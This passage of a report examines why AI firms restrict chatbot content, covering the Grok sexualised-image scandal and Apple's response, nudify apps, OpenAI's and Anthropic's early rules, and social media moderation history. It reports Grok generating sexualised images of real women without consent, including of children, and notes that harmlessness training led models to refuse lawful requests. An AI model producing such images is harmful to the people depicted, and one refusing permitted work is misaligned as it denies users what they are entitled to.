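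Requests for Grok images surged after 31 December, when Elon Musk posted one of himself in a bikini. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) estimated in *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that at least 41 percent, or 1.8 million, were sexualised images of women. They used one AI model to find women in 525,000 of the images and another to judge whether the pictures were sexual, then checked a selection by hand.

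The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, took a random sample of 20,000 images from a slightly longer period and classed 65 percent as sexualised, which implies about three million sexualised images in total. The sample included 101 sexualised images of children, from which the group estimated a total of more than 23,000 such images. The group counted swimwear as well as nudity as sexualised, and neither estimate was limited to pictures of real people who had not consented. But nobody disputes that Grok altered photographs of real women on a very large scale.

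The controversy also brought X more traffic. On 6 January its head of product, Nikita Bier, announced record engagement, without mentioning the images. Two days later X limited Grok's image generation on the platform to paying users. On 14 January it said that even paying users could no longer ask Grok's X account for pictures of real people in revealing clothing. Neither limit applied to Grok's own app or website.

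Three Democratic senators, Ron Wyden, Edward Markey and Ben Ray Luján, urged Apple and Google to remove X and Grok from their stores. They wrote that inaction would undermine the companies' claims "in public and in court" that app stores are safer than direct downloads, according to *Wyden, Markey and Lujan Urge Apple and Google to Remove X*, published by Wyden's office. This was a serious point for Apple, which has cited safety in antitrust cases to defend its control of the App Store.

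Apple made no public comment. It answered the senators on 30 January, but the letter became public only in April, when NBC News obtained it. According to the summary in The Next Web's *Apple secretly threatened to pull Grok from the App Store*, Apple found that X and Grok both broke its rules and demanded a plan for better moderation. It rejected xAI's first update because the changes "didn't go far enough". After the next round of changes, Apple decided that X had largely fixed its violations but Grok had not, so it rejected the new version of Grok and warned that it might remove the app. It approved a later version after further changes.

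The evidence is too weak to call Apple "the instigator of the changes", as MacRumors' *Apple Threatened to Pull Grok From App Store Over Sexualized Images* does. The quoted parts of Apple's letter don't date the rejections, and Apple was defending itself to senators who had accused it of doing nothing. xAI was also under pressure from governments, as regulators in Britain, the European Union and California had opened investigations and Indonesia had blocked Grok.

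One detail does support Apple's account, in which X complied before Grok did. The limits of 14 January applied only to X, and about a week later Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* noted that the separate Grok app was reportedly still undressing people. When the Tech Transparency Project tested Grok's iPhone and Android apps for its April report, both refused to remove women's clothes.

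Users could still get sexualised images through X. Fontana and colleagues collected about two million public conversations with Grok between 19 February and 27 March, and used an AI model and human checks to analyse some 50,000 in which it generated an image. About 3 percent of these contained a sexualised image of a real person made without consent. Nearly a quarter of the targets were private individuals. The January estimates were far higher, but they counted any sexualised image, so the figures are not directly comparable. NBC News also found dozens of new cases that spring, in which users asked for towels, sports bras or bunny costumes instead of bikinis, according to 9to5Mac's *Apple reportedly threatened to remove Grok from the App Store*.

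### Why did Apple act quietly?

Apple said it contacted the developers after receiving complaints and seeing news coverage, so by its own account others found the problem first. It has not explained why it kept the dispute private. heise online's *Grok allegedly close to App Store expulsion* reports a suspicion that the stores treat rich companies with large audiences more gently. A small developer's experience that January points the same way, although the alleged offence was different. The maker of the AI photo editor PhotoMagic wrote in *Pending Termination under Section 3.2(f)*, a post on Apple's forum, that it faced expulsion from Apple's developer programme and that its own audit had found risky templates involving a "kiss" or a "hug". In its notice, Apple accused the company of repeatedly trying to evade review.

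Having many users does not by itself protect an app from removal. In November 2026 Apple removed Talkie, a Chinese-developed chatbot app with 11 million monthly users, after reports that its characters had sent sexual messages to children (Sorace, 2026, *Apple pulls Chinese-developed AI chatbot from App Store*). Apple had other reasons to be careful with Musk. xAI had sued Apple in August 2025, accusing it of favouring ChatGPT in the App Store, and would surely have cited a removal as further proof. Musk also had political influence. The senators complained that, after pressure from the Department of Homeland Security, both stores had quickly removed apps for reporting immigration raids.

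A private threat let Apple seek changes without losing a popular app or starting a public fight, but people went on downloading Grok while Apple considered it to be breaking the rules. In June 2026 Apple added a similar procedure to its guidelines, according to MacRumors' *Apple Updates App Store Guidelines With Stricter Rules for Low-Quality Apps* (2026). If Apple finds forbidden content in an app, it will ask the developer to remove it and submit a plan, and may then suspend the app until it improves. Apple can remove an app immediately for egregious or repeated violations.

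Much less is known about Google. iDrop News' *The Grok-Apple Standoff* notes that it did not publish a reply to the senators. Both apps stayed in its store. Google may have negotiated privately too. Its policy explicitly names sexual deepfakes made without consent, so it could not have claimed that its rules were unclear.

### What the gatekeepers miss

While the stores were under pressure over Grok, they were also offering many smaller "nudify" apps, which use AI to undress people in photographs. Tech Transparency Project's *Broken Promises* reported in January 2026 that 55 apps in Google's store and 47 in Apple's could show women nude or in minimal clothing, including 38 in both. People had downloaded the apps 705 million times and spent $117 million on them. Those totals overstate the demand for fake nudes, since many of the apps have innocent uses. Apple said it removed 28 apps after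 the group and CNBC contacted it, and Google removed 31.

For its April follow-up, *Dangerous by Design*, the group searched both stores for terms such as "nudify" and "undress" and tested the top results.

| | Apple | Google |
|---|---|---|
| Different apps found | 46 | 49 |
| Apps that could undress women | 18 | 20 |
| Apps removed after the report | 15 | 7 |

Both stores also ran advertisements for such apps alongside the results and suggested search terms that led to more of them. Researchers at Cornell and Georgetown tested 155 face-swapping apps and found that 109 could make nonconsensual nudes, according to Indicator's *Most faceswap apps in the Apple and Google stores*. The stores could very likely have found these apps themselves, since outsiders did so with a search box and a few test photographs. In an April 2026 letter, Senator Ossoff's office asked Apple how many it had identified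 through its own checks.

Some developers deceive the reviewers. Apple removed more nudify apps in July 2026 after legal action, Pal (2026) reported in *Apple is finally removing AI apps that can digitally undress anyone*. In October it explicitly banned such apps, including those that pose as ordinary photo editors. Sherman (2026), in *Apple and Google Must Answer for 'Nudify' Apps*, calls the change close to empty because Apple's existing rules already prohibited them. Sherman campaigns against the app stores' conduct, but events over the next few weeks supported the criticism. In early November, *Wired* exposed a network of more than 400 apps that could be used to make deepfakes, and Apple removed 19 that had hidden such tools behind ordinary features, according to AppleInsider's *Hundreds of AI apps were part of a network* (2026).

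Even perfect enforcement would leave other ways to offer or make restricted content. Apple does not review websites, and in its guidelines it directs developers who dislike its rules to "the open Internet". In the European Union and Japan, developers can also offer iPhone apps through other stores, where Apple applies some of its guidelines but not its bans on pornography and mean-spirited content. Someone who runs an open-weight image model at home needs no app store, card payment or supplier's permission.

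### Do the dates fit?

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI begins reviewing its customers' applications |
| April 2021 | Latitude filters AI Dungeon at OpenAI's demand |
| October 2021 | Mastercard's rules on adult content take effect |
| November 2021 | OpenAI publishes its nine forbidden categories |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI opens ChatGPT on the web |
| 18 May 2023 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT's iPhone app in the United States |
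| 25 July 2023 | OpenAI releases the Android app |
| October 2023 | Google Play announces its first separate policy on generative AI |

App store rules cannot have caused ChatGPT's first restrictions. OpenAI published its list of forbidden content eighteen months before it had an iPhone app, and ChatGPT was already refusing requests when it opened on the web. Google's policy came almost two years after OpenAI's list and covers several of the same subjects, including sexual content, self-harm, harassment, deception and malware. If either company influenced the other, OpenAI is more likely to have influenced Google. Character.AI also began on the web and was filtering sexual content months before it released a phone app in May 2023.

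Payment companies are harder to rule out based on timing. OpenAI was already charging customers in 2021, and Mastercard's new rules took effect only a month before OpenAI banned adult content. But those rules allow lawful pornography if the seller can prove the performers' age and consent, and OpenAI's product at the time produced only text, which involves no performers. OpenAI attributed the ban to weaknesses in its filters instead. Mastercard's adult-content rules also gave OpenAI no reason to ban campaign speeches.

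App stores' demands might explain more of the restrictions on products that began on phones, but their influence was uneven even there. Luka, the maker of the companion app Replika, sold erotic role play to subscribers for years while both stores carried the app. Luka removed the feature in February 2023, the same month the Italian data protection authority acted against the company, and neither store is known to have demanded the change.

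Pressure from gatekeepers therefore explains some later restrictions, such as Civitai's, and probably part of xAI's retreat in January 2026. It also gives firms a reason not to loosen their rules, because a firm whose chatbot earns money from iPhone users has more to lose than one whose chatbot is only on the web. No public evidence shows that a store, card network or cloud company told OpenAI what to forbid in its 2020 and 2021 rules. In the dispute over AI Dungeon, OpenAI was itself the gatekeeper, and its staff decided what Latitude's players could not write.

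## Did firms act from conviction, or to keep regulators away?

OpenAI's staff began worrying about misuse before the company had anything to sell, years before the AI Dungeon dispute. They may simply have believed that some content was harmful. Firms may also have restricted content because an abusive chatbot is a bad product, or because they hoped lawmakers would not regulate firms that restrained themselves.

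### OpenAI before it had customers

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) lists the malicious uses the company feared: misleading news articles, impersonation, fake or abusive social media posts, and spam. OpenAI therefore published only a much smaller version of the model. It called the decision an experiment and acknowledged that it might be wrong and that other researchers could build the same thing. It hoped to give them time to discuss when such systems should be published.

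Some researchers accused OpenAI of exaggerating the danger to attract attention. In May the company adopted what it called a staged release, publishing larger versions one at a time and studying the effects in between. Cornell University researchers asked people to rate the credibility of text from the three larger versions. The table gives each version's size in parameters, the adjustable numbers in a model.

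| Published in 2019 | Parameters | Credibility, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| February | About 120 million | – |
| May | About 350 million | 6.07 |
| August | About 770 million | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 6.91 |

Text from the full GPT-2 model was only slightly more credible than text from the previous version, which made OpenAI more willing to publish the full model. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda, but the company had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far". MIT Technology Review reported that OpenAI considered staged release worth repeating.

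The absence of misuse could mean that the fear was exaggerated or the caution had worked. Either way, few of the other motives apply to OpenAI in 2019. It had no customers, no app in a store and no established product to protect, and a lawsuit over a free research model was unlikely. A wish for publicity would explain the announcement, but it explains the nine months of follow-up research less well.

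### From GPT-2 to a list of forbidden content

The GPT-2 decision restricted access to a model rather than what people could write with it, but the fears behind it also influenced OpenAI's later content rules. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) explains that the company first aimed its guidelines at dangers its research had led it to expect, such as misleading political content and malware. This is the company's own retrospective account, but it matches the fears OpenAI published in 2019.

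Conviction is therefore the best explanation so far for the ban on political content. Lawsuits, app stores and the example of Facebook gave OpenAI little reason to stop customers from writing campaign leaflets. Fear of automated propaganda gave it a stronger reason, and also explains why it prohibited tweet generators in February 2021. The same fear led the company to limit the length of GPT-3's answers, since earlier propagandists had written long articles by hand. A trial later showed that the limits had little effect on violations.

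OpenAI was surprised by how customers misused GPT-3. It stopped hundreds of people who were doing so, and propaganda was less prominent among the cases than it had expected. The cases included spam for dubious medical products and role play of racist fantasies. OpenAI had not listed sex among the dangers in 2019, but it later found that erotic content was correlated with misuse, which may help explain why it banned adult content so broadly.

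OpenAI's review of GPT-3 applications followed from the same fears. OpenAI considered a product riskier the more freely its users could generate text. It preferred products that kept a person in control, filtered the output or stuck to one topic. In its review form, OpenAI promised developers an approval, a rejection or more questions, typically within two business days. In November 2022, the company stopped requiring developers to register their applications. It said in a forum post, *We no longer require you to register your applications with OpenAI*, that monitoring would prevent misuse more effectively "while reducing up-front friction".

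These controls were also good for business. OpenAI gave three reasons for selling access to GPT-3 instead of publishing it. The first was revenue, and the others were that few firms could afford to run such large models themselves and that selling access let OpenAI control misuse. A company that cared only about money would also have kept the model private, so this decision is weak evidence of OpenAI's motives.

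The dispute over AI Dungeon is a better test, because OpenAI's rules cost it business. According to AI Dungeon's *OpenAI and Filters*, OpenAI let Latitude, the game's developer, choose between quickly building its own filter and adopting OpenAI's, which blocked sex and fantasy violence. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said of sexual stories involving children, "This is not the future for AI that any of us want" (Futurism). Almost any motive would lead a firm to ban those stories, but OpenAI's filter also blocked lawful scenes that are common in adventure games. Techdirt's *Content Moderation Case Study* reports that from August 2021 Latitude sent requests that triggered the filter to its own models instead of OpenAI's. OpenAI thus gave up some paid use of its model rather than generate lawful content it disapproved of, though fear of embarrassment could have led it to do the same.

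### Why Anthropic taught models to refuse

Former OpenAI employees, including Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark, founded Anthropic in 2021. All three had worked on the GPT-2 announcement. That December, more than a year before the company released Claude, *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) proposed that an AI system should be "helpful, honest, and harmless". It defined a harmless system as one that avoids being offensive or discriminatory, even through subtext, declines to help with dangerous acts such as building a bomb, and takes care with advice that could have serious consequences.

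They mainly feared that future systems might do devastating damage if people could not control them, so they wanted to practise on the models they already had. This helps explain why a company worried about catastrophe would bother to restrict rude jokes. If developers can't stop a weak model from insulting people, they have little reason to expect to control a powerful one.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic trained such a model. Paid workers chatted with it and compared two answers at each step. For helpfulness, they asked for assistance and chose the better answer. For harmlessness, they tried to provoke the model and chose the *worse* answer. Anthropic used these choices to train a second program, a preference model, to predict which answers people would favour. It then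 adjusted the assistant to produce answers that the preference model scored highly.

The aims of helpfulness and harmlessness conflicted. A preference model trained only on helpfulness did much worse than chance at judging harmlessness, and vice versa. Refusing was an easy way to score well on harmlessness, and because the workers had picked out only bad answers, the data contained few examples of a good reply to a harmful request. One early version was therefore hard to provoke but not very helpful. Anthropic partly corrected this by training on more requests for help. A model can thus refuse lawful requests that nobody at the company decided to ban, because of how the company collected its training data.

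Anthropic had no public chatbot that could embarrass it or get it sued, so this research is good evidence of conviction. But the research may also have had a commercial motive. The new company presumably hoped to sell a model, and Bai and colleagues argued that models with this training were likely to be more "deployable".

### Whose values?

Critics accept that the companies' staff had convictions but describe them as the political preferences of liberal Californians. President Trump took up this charge in a July 2025 order against "woke AI". Askell and colleagues conceded that views of harm vary between people and cultures. If a company trains its model to avoid offence "through subtext or bias", somebody has to decide what is offensive, and that person's politics may affect the decision.

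Some evidence supports the charge. Researchers who gave ChatGPT political questionnaires in 2023 mostly got left-of-centre answers, and in 2024 Google's Gemini refused some requests for pictures of white people. Bai and colleagues published a sample answer from Anthropic's model to the question of whether two men should be allowed to marry. The model disclaimed any opinion, then answered yes "under U.S. law" and added that 60 percent of Americans supported same-sex marriage. A conservative might read that answer as advocacy, while a liberal might consider it a statement of fact. Owners' preferences can matter too. Elon Musk complained that other companies were training AI to be "woke" before xAI released the more permissive Grok.

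Other evidence counts against the charge. Anthropic mostly let its paid workers decide what was helpful or harmful "as they see fit", although its staff chose the workers and wrote the instructions, and the workers' own politics could have affected the result. Bai and colleagues also found that training made the model write more positively about all the races and religions they tested, but the test was too crude to show whether the differences between groups had changed.

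The written rules are harder to explain by politics. OpenAI's ban on campaign material applied to every party, and its bans on spam and malware favoured no political side. Its hate category resembled one that Facebook had used for years. Staff politics could more easily have influenced how models handled borderline requests, because a general rule against hate leaves a lot to judgement. A model's left-leaning answers to a questionnaire do not prove that this happened, since the slant could come from the training text or the paid workers instead of a company's rules.

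### When is a restriction just good design?

A model trained only to continue text is a poor assistant. If someone types "What is the capital of France?", it may continue with "What is the capital of Spain?", because many web pages are lists of quiz questions. It may also answer a polite question with a slur, because its training text included insults. A firm has to train the model out of this behavior before selling it as an assistant, so the need for a sellable product is enough to explain some restrictions.

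OpenAI's experience supports this. It trained a version of GPT-3, called InstructGPT, to follow instructions. *Lessons learned* reported that developers overwhelmingly preferred it to the original. OpenAI said it had started the work as research into controlling future AI, not to please customers, but found that customers liked models that stayed on task and produced fewer harmful or incorrect answers.

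Customers' preference for InstructGPT does not show that they wanted refusals. Bai and colleagues point out that OpenAI trained it to be helpful but did not include harmlessness training. Bai and colleagues also asked paid workers to compare answers from two Anthropic models with answers by professional writers. The workers preferred the helpful and harmless model's answers to the writers' 56 percent of the time, and those of a model trained only to be helpful 51 percent of the time. The requests were mostly innocent, so the comparison did not test how people react to refusals, but it suggests that a model can be a good assistant without learning to refuse. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic first trained a purely helpful assistant and then made it harmless.

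Product quality therefore explains why a firm removes abuse that nobody requested, but it poorly explains bans on content that users want. In November 2021 OpenAI prohibited customers from "knowingly generating" its nine forbidden categories, so the rule was aimed at people who wanted the content. For AI Dungeon's players, OpenAI's filter made the product worse. A supplier might still restrict its model to suit business customers who fear a scandal, but the motive would again be fear of embarrassment. OpenAI acknowledged that what is good for a user may be bad for society, and promised to invest in safety even if this reduced commercial usefulness.

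### How restraint can prevent a law

A firm that shares none of these convictions may still restrict content if it expects a stricter law otherwise. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, analysed this strategy mathematically, using pollution as their example. Their model has three stages:

1. Firms decide how much pollution to cut voluntarily.
2. Citizens see the cut and decide whether to campaign for a law. If they do, they and the firms both lobby, and the government decides how much more the firms must cut.
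3. The firms make and sell their products, bearing the cost of both cuts.

Campaigning is expensive, because citizens have to inform themselves, organise and then lobby. Let *V* be the voluntary cut and *M* the further cut that a law would require. *U* is a citizen's well-being at a given level of pollution control, *f* is that citizen's share of the cost of organising, and *m* is what he or she spends on lobbying. Citizens stay at home if

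*U*(*V*) ≥ *U*(*V* + *M*) − *m* − *f*

Citizens campaign for a law only if it is worth more to them than the campaign costs. Suppose a strict law is worth $10 to each citizen and a campaign costs each of them $6. They will campaign, because they gain $4. But if the firms voluntarily make an improvement worth $4, the same law would add only $6. Citizens would then gain nothing by campaigning, so the firms avoid the strict law by making a smaller improvement.

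Firms make voluntary cuts to prevent a law only when the cost of campaigning for one is moderate. If the cost is very high, a law is unlikely and firms have no need to act. If it is very low, firms would have to cut so much to satisfy citizens that they may prefer to fight the law. Firms can prevent a law in more cases if they act together. Maxwell and colleagues also show that, under certain conditions, preventing a law leaves both firms and citizens better off than fighting over one, because both save the cost of lobbying.

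Maxwell and colleagues tested the theory on 17 toxic chemicals that, they write, the government did not regulate. American industry's releases of these chemicals fell by 40 percent between 1987 and 1992. They measured the threat of regulation by conservation group membership in each state. Heavy pollution may itself lead people to join such groups, so they used a statistical method that allows for this. States with higher predicted membership had lower releases. This supports the theory, but firms may also have cut releases to avoid embarrassment, since they had to disclose them from 1987 and members of conservation groups are the people most likely to complain.

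The model of factory pollution assumes that firms can't reverse a voluntary cut, for example because they have built cleaner equipment. But an AI firm can rewrite its usage policy quickly and train its next chatbot differently. Citizens who understood this would have less reason to give up their campaign, and a firm that had escaped a law would have less reason to keep its promise.

### Did AI firms try it?

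The theory that firms restrain themselves to keep regulators away fits OpenAI's first rules badly. In 2020 and 2021 American lawmakers were paying little attention to text generators. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, but the draft did not yet deal with general-purpose models. The theory predicts that firms facing so little threat of a law would do nothing. OpenAI had even asked governments to monitor AI more closely in its GPT-2 announcement, and suggested that politicians consider penalties for misuse. But those penalties would have fallen on users, not on companies like OpenAI.

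The advice that Cohere, OpenAI and AI21 Labs issued together in June 2022 is a closer match, because it was public and collective. Klyman quotes its recommendation that developers publish terms of use that prohibit "material harm", such as "spam, fraud, or astroturfing". OpenAI had already banned all three, so the statement required almost no change to its rules. An American law was still unlikely, so the firms were probably not trying to stop one. They may have hoped to influence future rules instead. Companies sometimes restrain themselves for that reason. An article published by the Cato Institute describes how the aluminium maker Alcoa cut its greenhouse gas emissions, then supported a climate law that would give credit for past cuts.

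The theory fits the White House commitments of July 2023 much better. ChatGPT had made AI a national issue, Congress was holding hearings, and seven leading firms made the same promises at the same time. Eight more joined in September, and Apple followed in July 2024. But the firms said they would keep the commitments only until regulation covered the same issues, so their official position was that the commitments would precede a law rather than replace it. The White House had also asked for the promises, and within months it issued an executive order that expanded on them.

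Congress passed no general AI law afterwards, but that does not prove the strategy worked, since Congress had also failed to pass a general privacy law. In *We follow safety commitments, say US AI players. But is self-regulation enough?*, Miller (2024) reports that David Evan Harris, who had worked on responsible AI at Meta and later helped California legislators draft AI bills, said technology companies weakened or killed bills they disliked. This suggests that the companies relied on lobbying as well as restraint. Others in the industry called for regulation. Miller reports that Dario Amodei, by then Anthropic's chief executive, expected mandatory safety tests for powerful systems to become necessary.

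The commitments had little to do with what chatbots refuse, since firms promised to report inappropriate uses but not to ban any. Most of the early content restrictions were already in place when firms made them.

### Did firms keep the White House commitments?

Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. They scored each of the 16 companies on these questions using evidence the company had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored all 480 company-question pairs and agreed on about three quarters, and the whole team settled the rest.

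The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 percent, and Apple lowest, with 13, though Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. The first seven signatories averaged 69 percent, and the eight that joined that September averaged about 45. Every company except Apple had reported inappropriate uses of its models, but only Google and Inflection, a chatbot startup, showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams.

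Firms trying to prevent a law would be expected to produce this pattern, since only visible restraint can persuade citizens not to campaign for one. But the scoring method would produce much the same pattern whatever the firms' motives, because a firm got no credit for anything it kept private. A low score may therefore reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise. A high score also does not show that the commitments changed anything, because Wang and colleagues did not measure what the firms were doing before they signed. OpenAI, for example, had published its forbidden uses long before 2023.

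Journalists who asked the companies directly got more favourable answers. Miller reports that six of the first seven signatories described in detail what they had done, including safety tests and watermarks for AI-generated images. Inflection sent only a general statement. None mentioned an audit. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, told senators that she had learned there "how fragile internal guardrails are when money is on the line".

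### How to tell the motives apart

Several motives could have led a firm to the same rule, but they predict different dates, topics and kinds of firm.

| Motive | When firms restrict content | What they restrict | Which firms restrict most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of lawsuits | After suits or rulings, or when lawyers expect them | Content that injures someone who can sue, such as libel or encouragement of suicide | Rich firms, and those with young or vulnerable users |
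| Fear of embarrassment | After a scandal; they loosen rules when the public mocks refusals | Whatever looks shocking in a screenshot | Famous brands with other products to protect |
| Habits from social media | As soon as they need written rules | The platforms' old categories, even where they fit badly | Firms that own platforms or hire their staff |
| Demands of gatekeepers | When they enter an app store, take card payments or receive a warning | What the gatekeeper forbids, especially sexual content | Small firms that depend on one store, processor or supplier |
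| Conviction about harm | Before they have customers or scandals, and even when it costs them business | Dangers that their own staff study, such as propaganda | Firms whose founders worry about AI, whatever their size |
| Political tastes of staff or owners | When they are founded, or when staff or owners change | Content that offends one political side | Firms whose staff or owners share strong political views |
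| Product quality | When they turn a raw model into an assistant | Abuse and nonsense that nobody requested | All firms that sell assistants |
| Wish to prevent a law | When a law looks likely; they loosen rules when the threat fades | Subjects that worry lawmakers, in ways the public can see | Large firms that act together |

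## What became of social media companies' voluntary rules?

Most of a firm's motives for restricting content can fade. The public forgets a scandal, lawmakers lose interest, or a new owner buys the company. Chatbots are too new to show what usually happens to the rules after that, but social media companies have been writing voluntary rules for about twenty years. They had fairly few until about 2015, added many between 2016 and 2021, and began dropping or narrowing them in late 2022.

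### The rulebooks expand, 2016 to 2021

In their first decade, the large platforms mainly removed pornography, threats, spam and illegal material. They rarely deleted posts for being false.

That changed in 2016, when politicians and journalists blamed the platforms for helping Islamic State find recruits and for spreading false stories during the American presidential election. That May, Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised the European Commission that they would review most reports of illegal hate speech within 24 hours. In December they agreed to share digital fingerprints of terrorist images and videos. Facebook also began paying outside organisations to check popular posts, and showed those the checkers rated false to fewer people. The programme included more than 90 organisations and covered over 60 languages, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta announces broad changes to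 fact-checking, content moderation policies* (2025).

The companies added more rules after later crises. In March 2019 a gunman used Facebook to broadcast his murder of worshippers at a mosque in Christchurch, New Zealand, and the company removed 1.5 million copies of the video in a day. It banned white nationalism later that month. YouTube banned Holocaust denial in June 2019. Facebook did so in October 2020, two years after its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, defended leaving such posts up. During the pandemic the platforms prohibited many false claims about COVID-19, and after the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021 they suspended Donald Trump.

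The law required few of these rules. The main exception was in Germany, where a 2017 law, NetzDG, made large platforms remove illegal posts quickly or risk fines of up to €50 million.

The platforms enforced their rules on hate much less than their written policies suggest. For *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026), Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues sampled 540,000 tweets from one day in September 2022, five weeks before Elon Musk bought Twitter. Three native speakers labelled each tweet according to Twitter's policy. Five months later, only 20 percent of the hateful tweets had disappeared, and they were barely more likely to disappear than harmless ones. Allowing for other differences, the removal rate was 29 percentage points higher for scams than for neutral tweets, and 17 points higher for adult content.

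Musk owned Twitter for most of those five months, so the figures partly reflect his management. But Tonneau and colleagues cite an even lower estimate from 2020, that Twitter removed 3.6 percent of hateful English tweets within a month, and leaked documents that put Facebook's rate at about 5 percent in 2021. The companies later cut back rules they had never enforced thoroughly.

### Three advertiser boycotts

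Advertisers could punish a platform without a law. In early 2017 *The Times* of London reported that YouTube was showing well-known companies' advertisements alongside extremist videos. About 250 brands suspended their spending, and analysts at the bank Nomura estimated that YouTube might lose $750 million. The loss hardly showed in the accounts of its parent company, Alphabet, whose revenue rose 21 percent in the second quarter. YouTube still stopped placing advertisements on very small channels and promised that Google would have more than 10,000 people working on content that might break its rules.

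In July 2020 more than 1,000 companies joined a boycott of Facebook that civil rights groups had organised over hate speech. Facebook's shares had fallen by 8 percent on 26 June, when the consumer goods company Unilever announced that it would stop advertising there. The same day, Zuckerberg said Facebook would ban more kinds of hateful advertisements and label newsworthy posts that broke its rules. The boycott did little damage to Facebook's revenue, which grew by 22 percent in the third quarter. The company had millions of small advertisers, and the 100 largest supplied only 16 percent of its revenue.

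Twitter was more vulnerable, because advertising brought in almost 90 percent of its revenue and it depended more on big brands. General Motors, Pfizer and Volkswagen paused their advertising within weeks of Musk's purchase of the company in October 2022. In July 2023, Musk said advertising revenue had fallen by about half. Apple, Disney and IBM suspended their advertising that November, after Musk endorsed an antisemitic post and a watchdog group found ads next to pro-Nazi content. Musk accused the departing advertisers of blackmail and used an obscenity in telling them to stay away.

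Twitter lost more money than Facebook but conceded less. Facebook made concessions over a boycott that barely affected its sales, probably because its managers cared about their reputation and the share price. Musk had taken Twitter private, so it had no share price to protect, and he could absorb losses that other chief executives would have had to justify to shareholders.

### Advertisers lose their common standard

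The boycotts had led the advertising industry to organise. According to the law firm Proskauer's summary of a later government complaint, the six largest advertising agencies began agreeing in 2018 on common "brand safety" standards, or rules about what content their clients' adverts should not appear beside. They worked through two trade bodies, one of which was the Global Alliance for Responsible Media (GARM), founded by the World Federation of Advertisers in 2019. In September 2020, Facebook, YouTube and Twitter agreed to adopt GARM's definitions of harmful content.

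Musk's company, by then called X, sued the federation and several large advertisers in August 2024, alleging an illegal boycott. The federation suspended GARM that month because of the suit (Social Media Today). The advertisers argued that each had decided independently to leave. A federal judge in Dallas dismissed the case in March 2026 (Reuters, *Judge dismisses lawsuit by Musk's X Corp accusing advertisers of illegal boycott*, 2026). The judge held that X had not shown the kind of harm that antitrust law addresses, even if it had lost revenue or had to cut its prices (Bloomberg Law, *Musk’s X Loses Suit Claiming Advertiser Boycott of Platform*, 2026).

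X lost in court, but the US government obtained much of what X had wanted. In September 2025 the FTC approved a $13.5 billion merger between two advertising agencies, Omnicom and IPG, on the condition that they not withhold advertising from publishers because of their political views unless a client specifically asked. In April 2026 the FTC and eight states accused three more agencies, WPP, Publicis and Dentsu, of illegal collusion, alleging that their shared standard on "misinformation" had cut off money from disfavoured political views. The three settled and agreed not to set such common standards. The FTC later reached a similar settlement with Havas, the last of the six.

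Because the agencies settled, no court decided whether the shared standards were illegal. Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, objects in *The FTC's Consent Order in the Omnicom Ad Agency Merger* that the FTC worried about boycotts and ignored the merger's likelier effects on competition. A single brand can still leave a platform, but agencies can no longer agree on what all their clients should avoid without legal risk. A firm therefore has less reason to fear that many advertisers will leave together if it loosens its rules. In 2025 the research firm Emarketer forecast that X's advertising revenue would grow for the first time since the sale, partly because some advertisers feared retaliation if they stayed away.

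### Twitter cuts its staff and its rules

The most detailed figures on Twitter's cuts come from Australia's eSafety Commissioner, a regulator that can compel online companies to answer questions. X reported the following numbers for its trust and safety staff worldwide.

| Staff | October 2022 | May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| All trust and safety staff, including contractors | 4,062 | 2,849 |
| Engineers | 279 | 55 |
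| Moderators employed by X | 107 | 51 |
| Moderators employed by contractors | 2,613 | 2,305 |

X kept most of the contractors who reviewed posts but lost 80 percent of the engineers who built and maintained the tools for finding violations. In November 2022 it also stopped enforcing its policy on COVID-19 misinformation and offered an amnesty to many suspended accounts. In April 2023 it deleted an explicit ban on deliberately referring to transgender people by their former names or the wrong gender. X said it would now leave more hateful posts up but show them to fewer people.

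In *X under Musk's leadership*, Hickey, Fessler and colleagues (2025) measured hate speech on X between January 2022 and June 2023. They sampled English posts from randomly chosen five-minute periods and looked for slurs from a fixed list. They then used Google's Perspective, a program that scores text for toxicity, to discard posts that were probably harmless. They read 100 of the remaining posts and judged 91 hateful. They also sampled posts containing common words, such as "thing", to see whether people were simply posting more.

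| Weekly average | Change after Musk's purchase |
|---|---|
| Hateful posts | About +50% |
| Ordinary posts | +8% |
| Likes on hateful posts | +70% |
| Likes on ordinary posts | +4% |

The rise in likes casts doubt on Musk's claim that users were seeing less hate, although likes are only a substitute for data on views. It is harder to tell whether the cuts caused the increase, because it began shortly before the purchase and the study had no comparison group. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Hate speech has increased by 50 % on the social network X* (2025), the researcher Amalia Álvarez Benjumea said that news events or a change in who used X could also explain it. An earlier study, *Auditing Elon Musk's Impact on Hate Speech and Bots* (2023), covered only the first weeks after the purchase. It found that the proportion of hate speech quadrupled immediately after the purchase among users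 who had posted hateful tweets in October or November 2022, and that the total number of hateful tweets rose sharply. X ended free data access for academics in 2023, so outsiders can no longer easily repeat such work.

*Filtering Offensive Content Changes Its Visibility but Not User Behavior* (2026) reports two randomised trials with 200,000 users of Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. The filter changed how visible offensive content was but not how users behaved. If larger platforms work the same way, looser moderation mainly exposes people to more abuse and does not make polite users abusive. But Nextdoor's users live near one another, so they may be more careful about what they write than strangers on X.

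### Meta and YouTube follow

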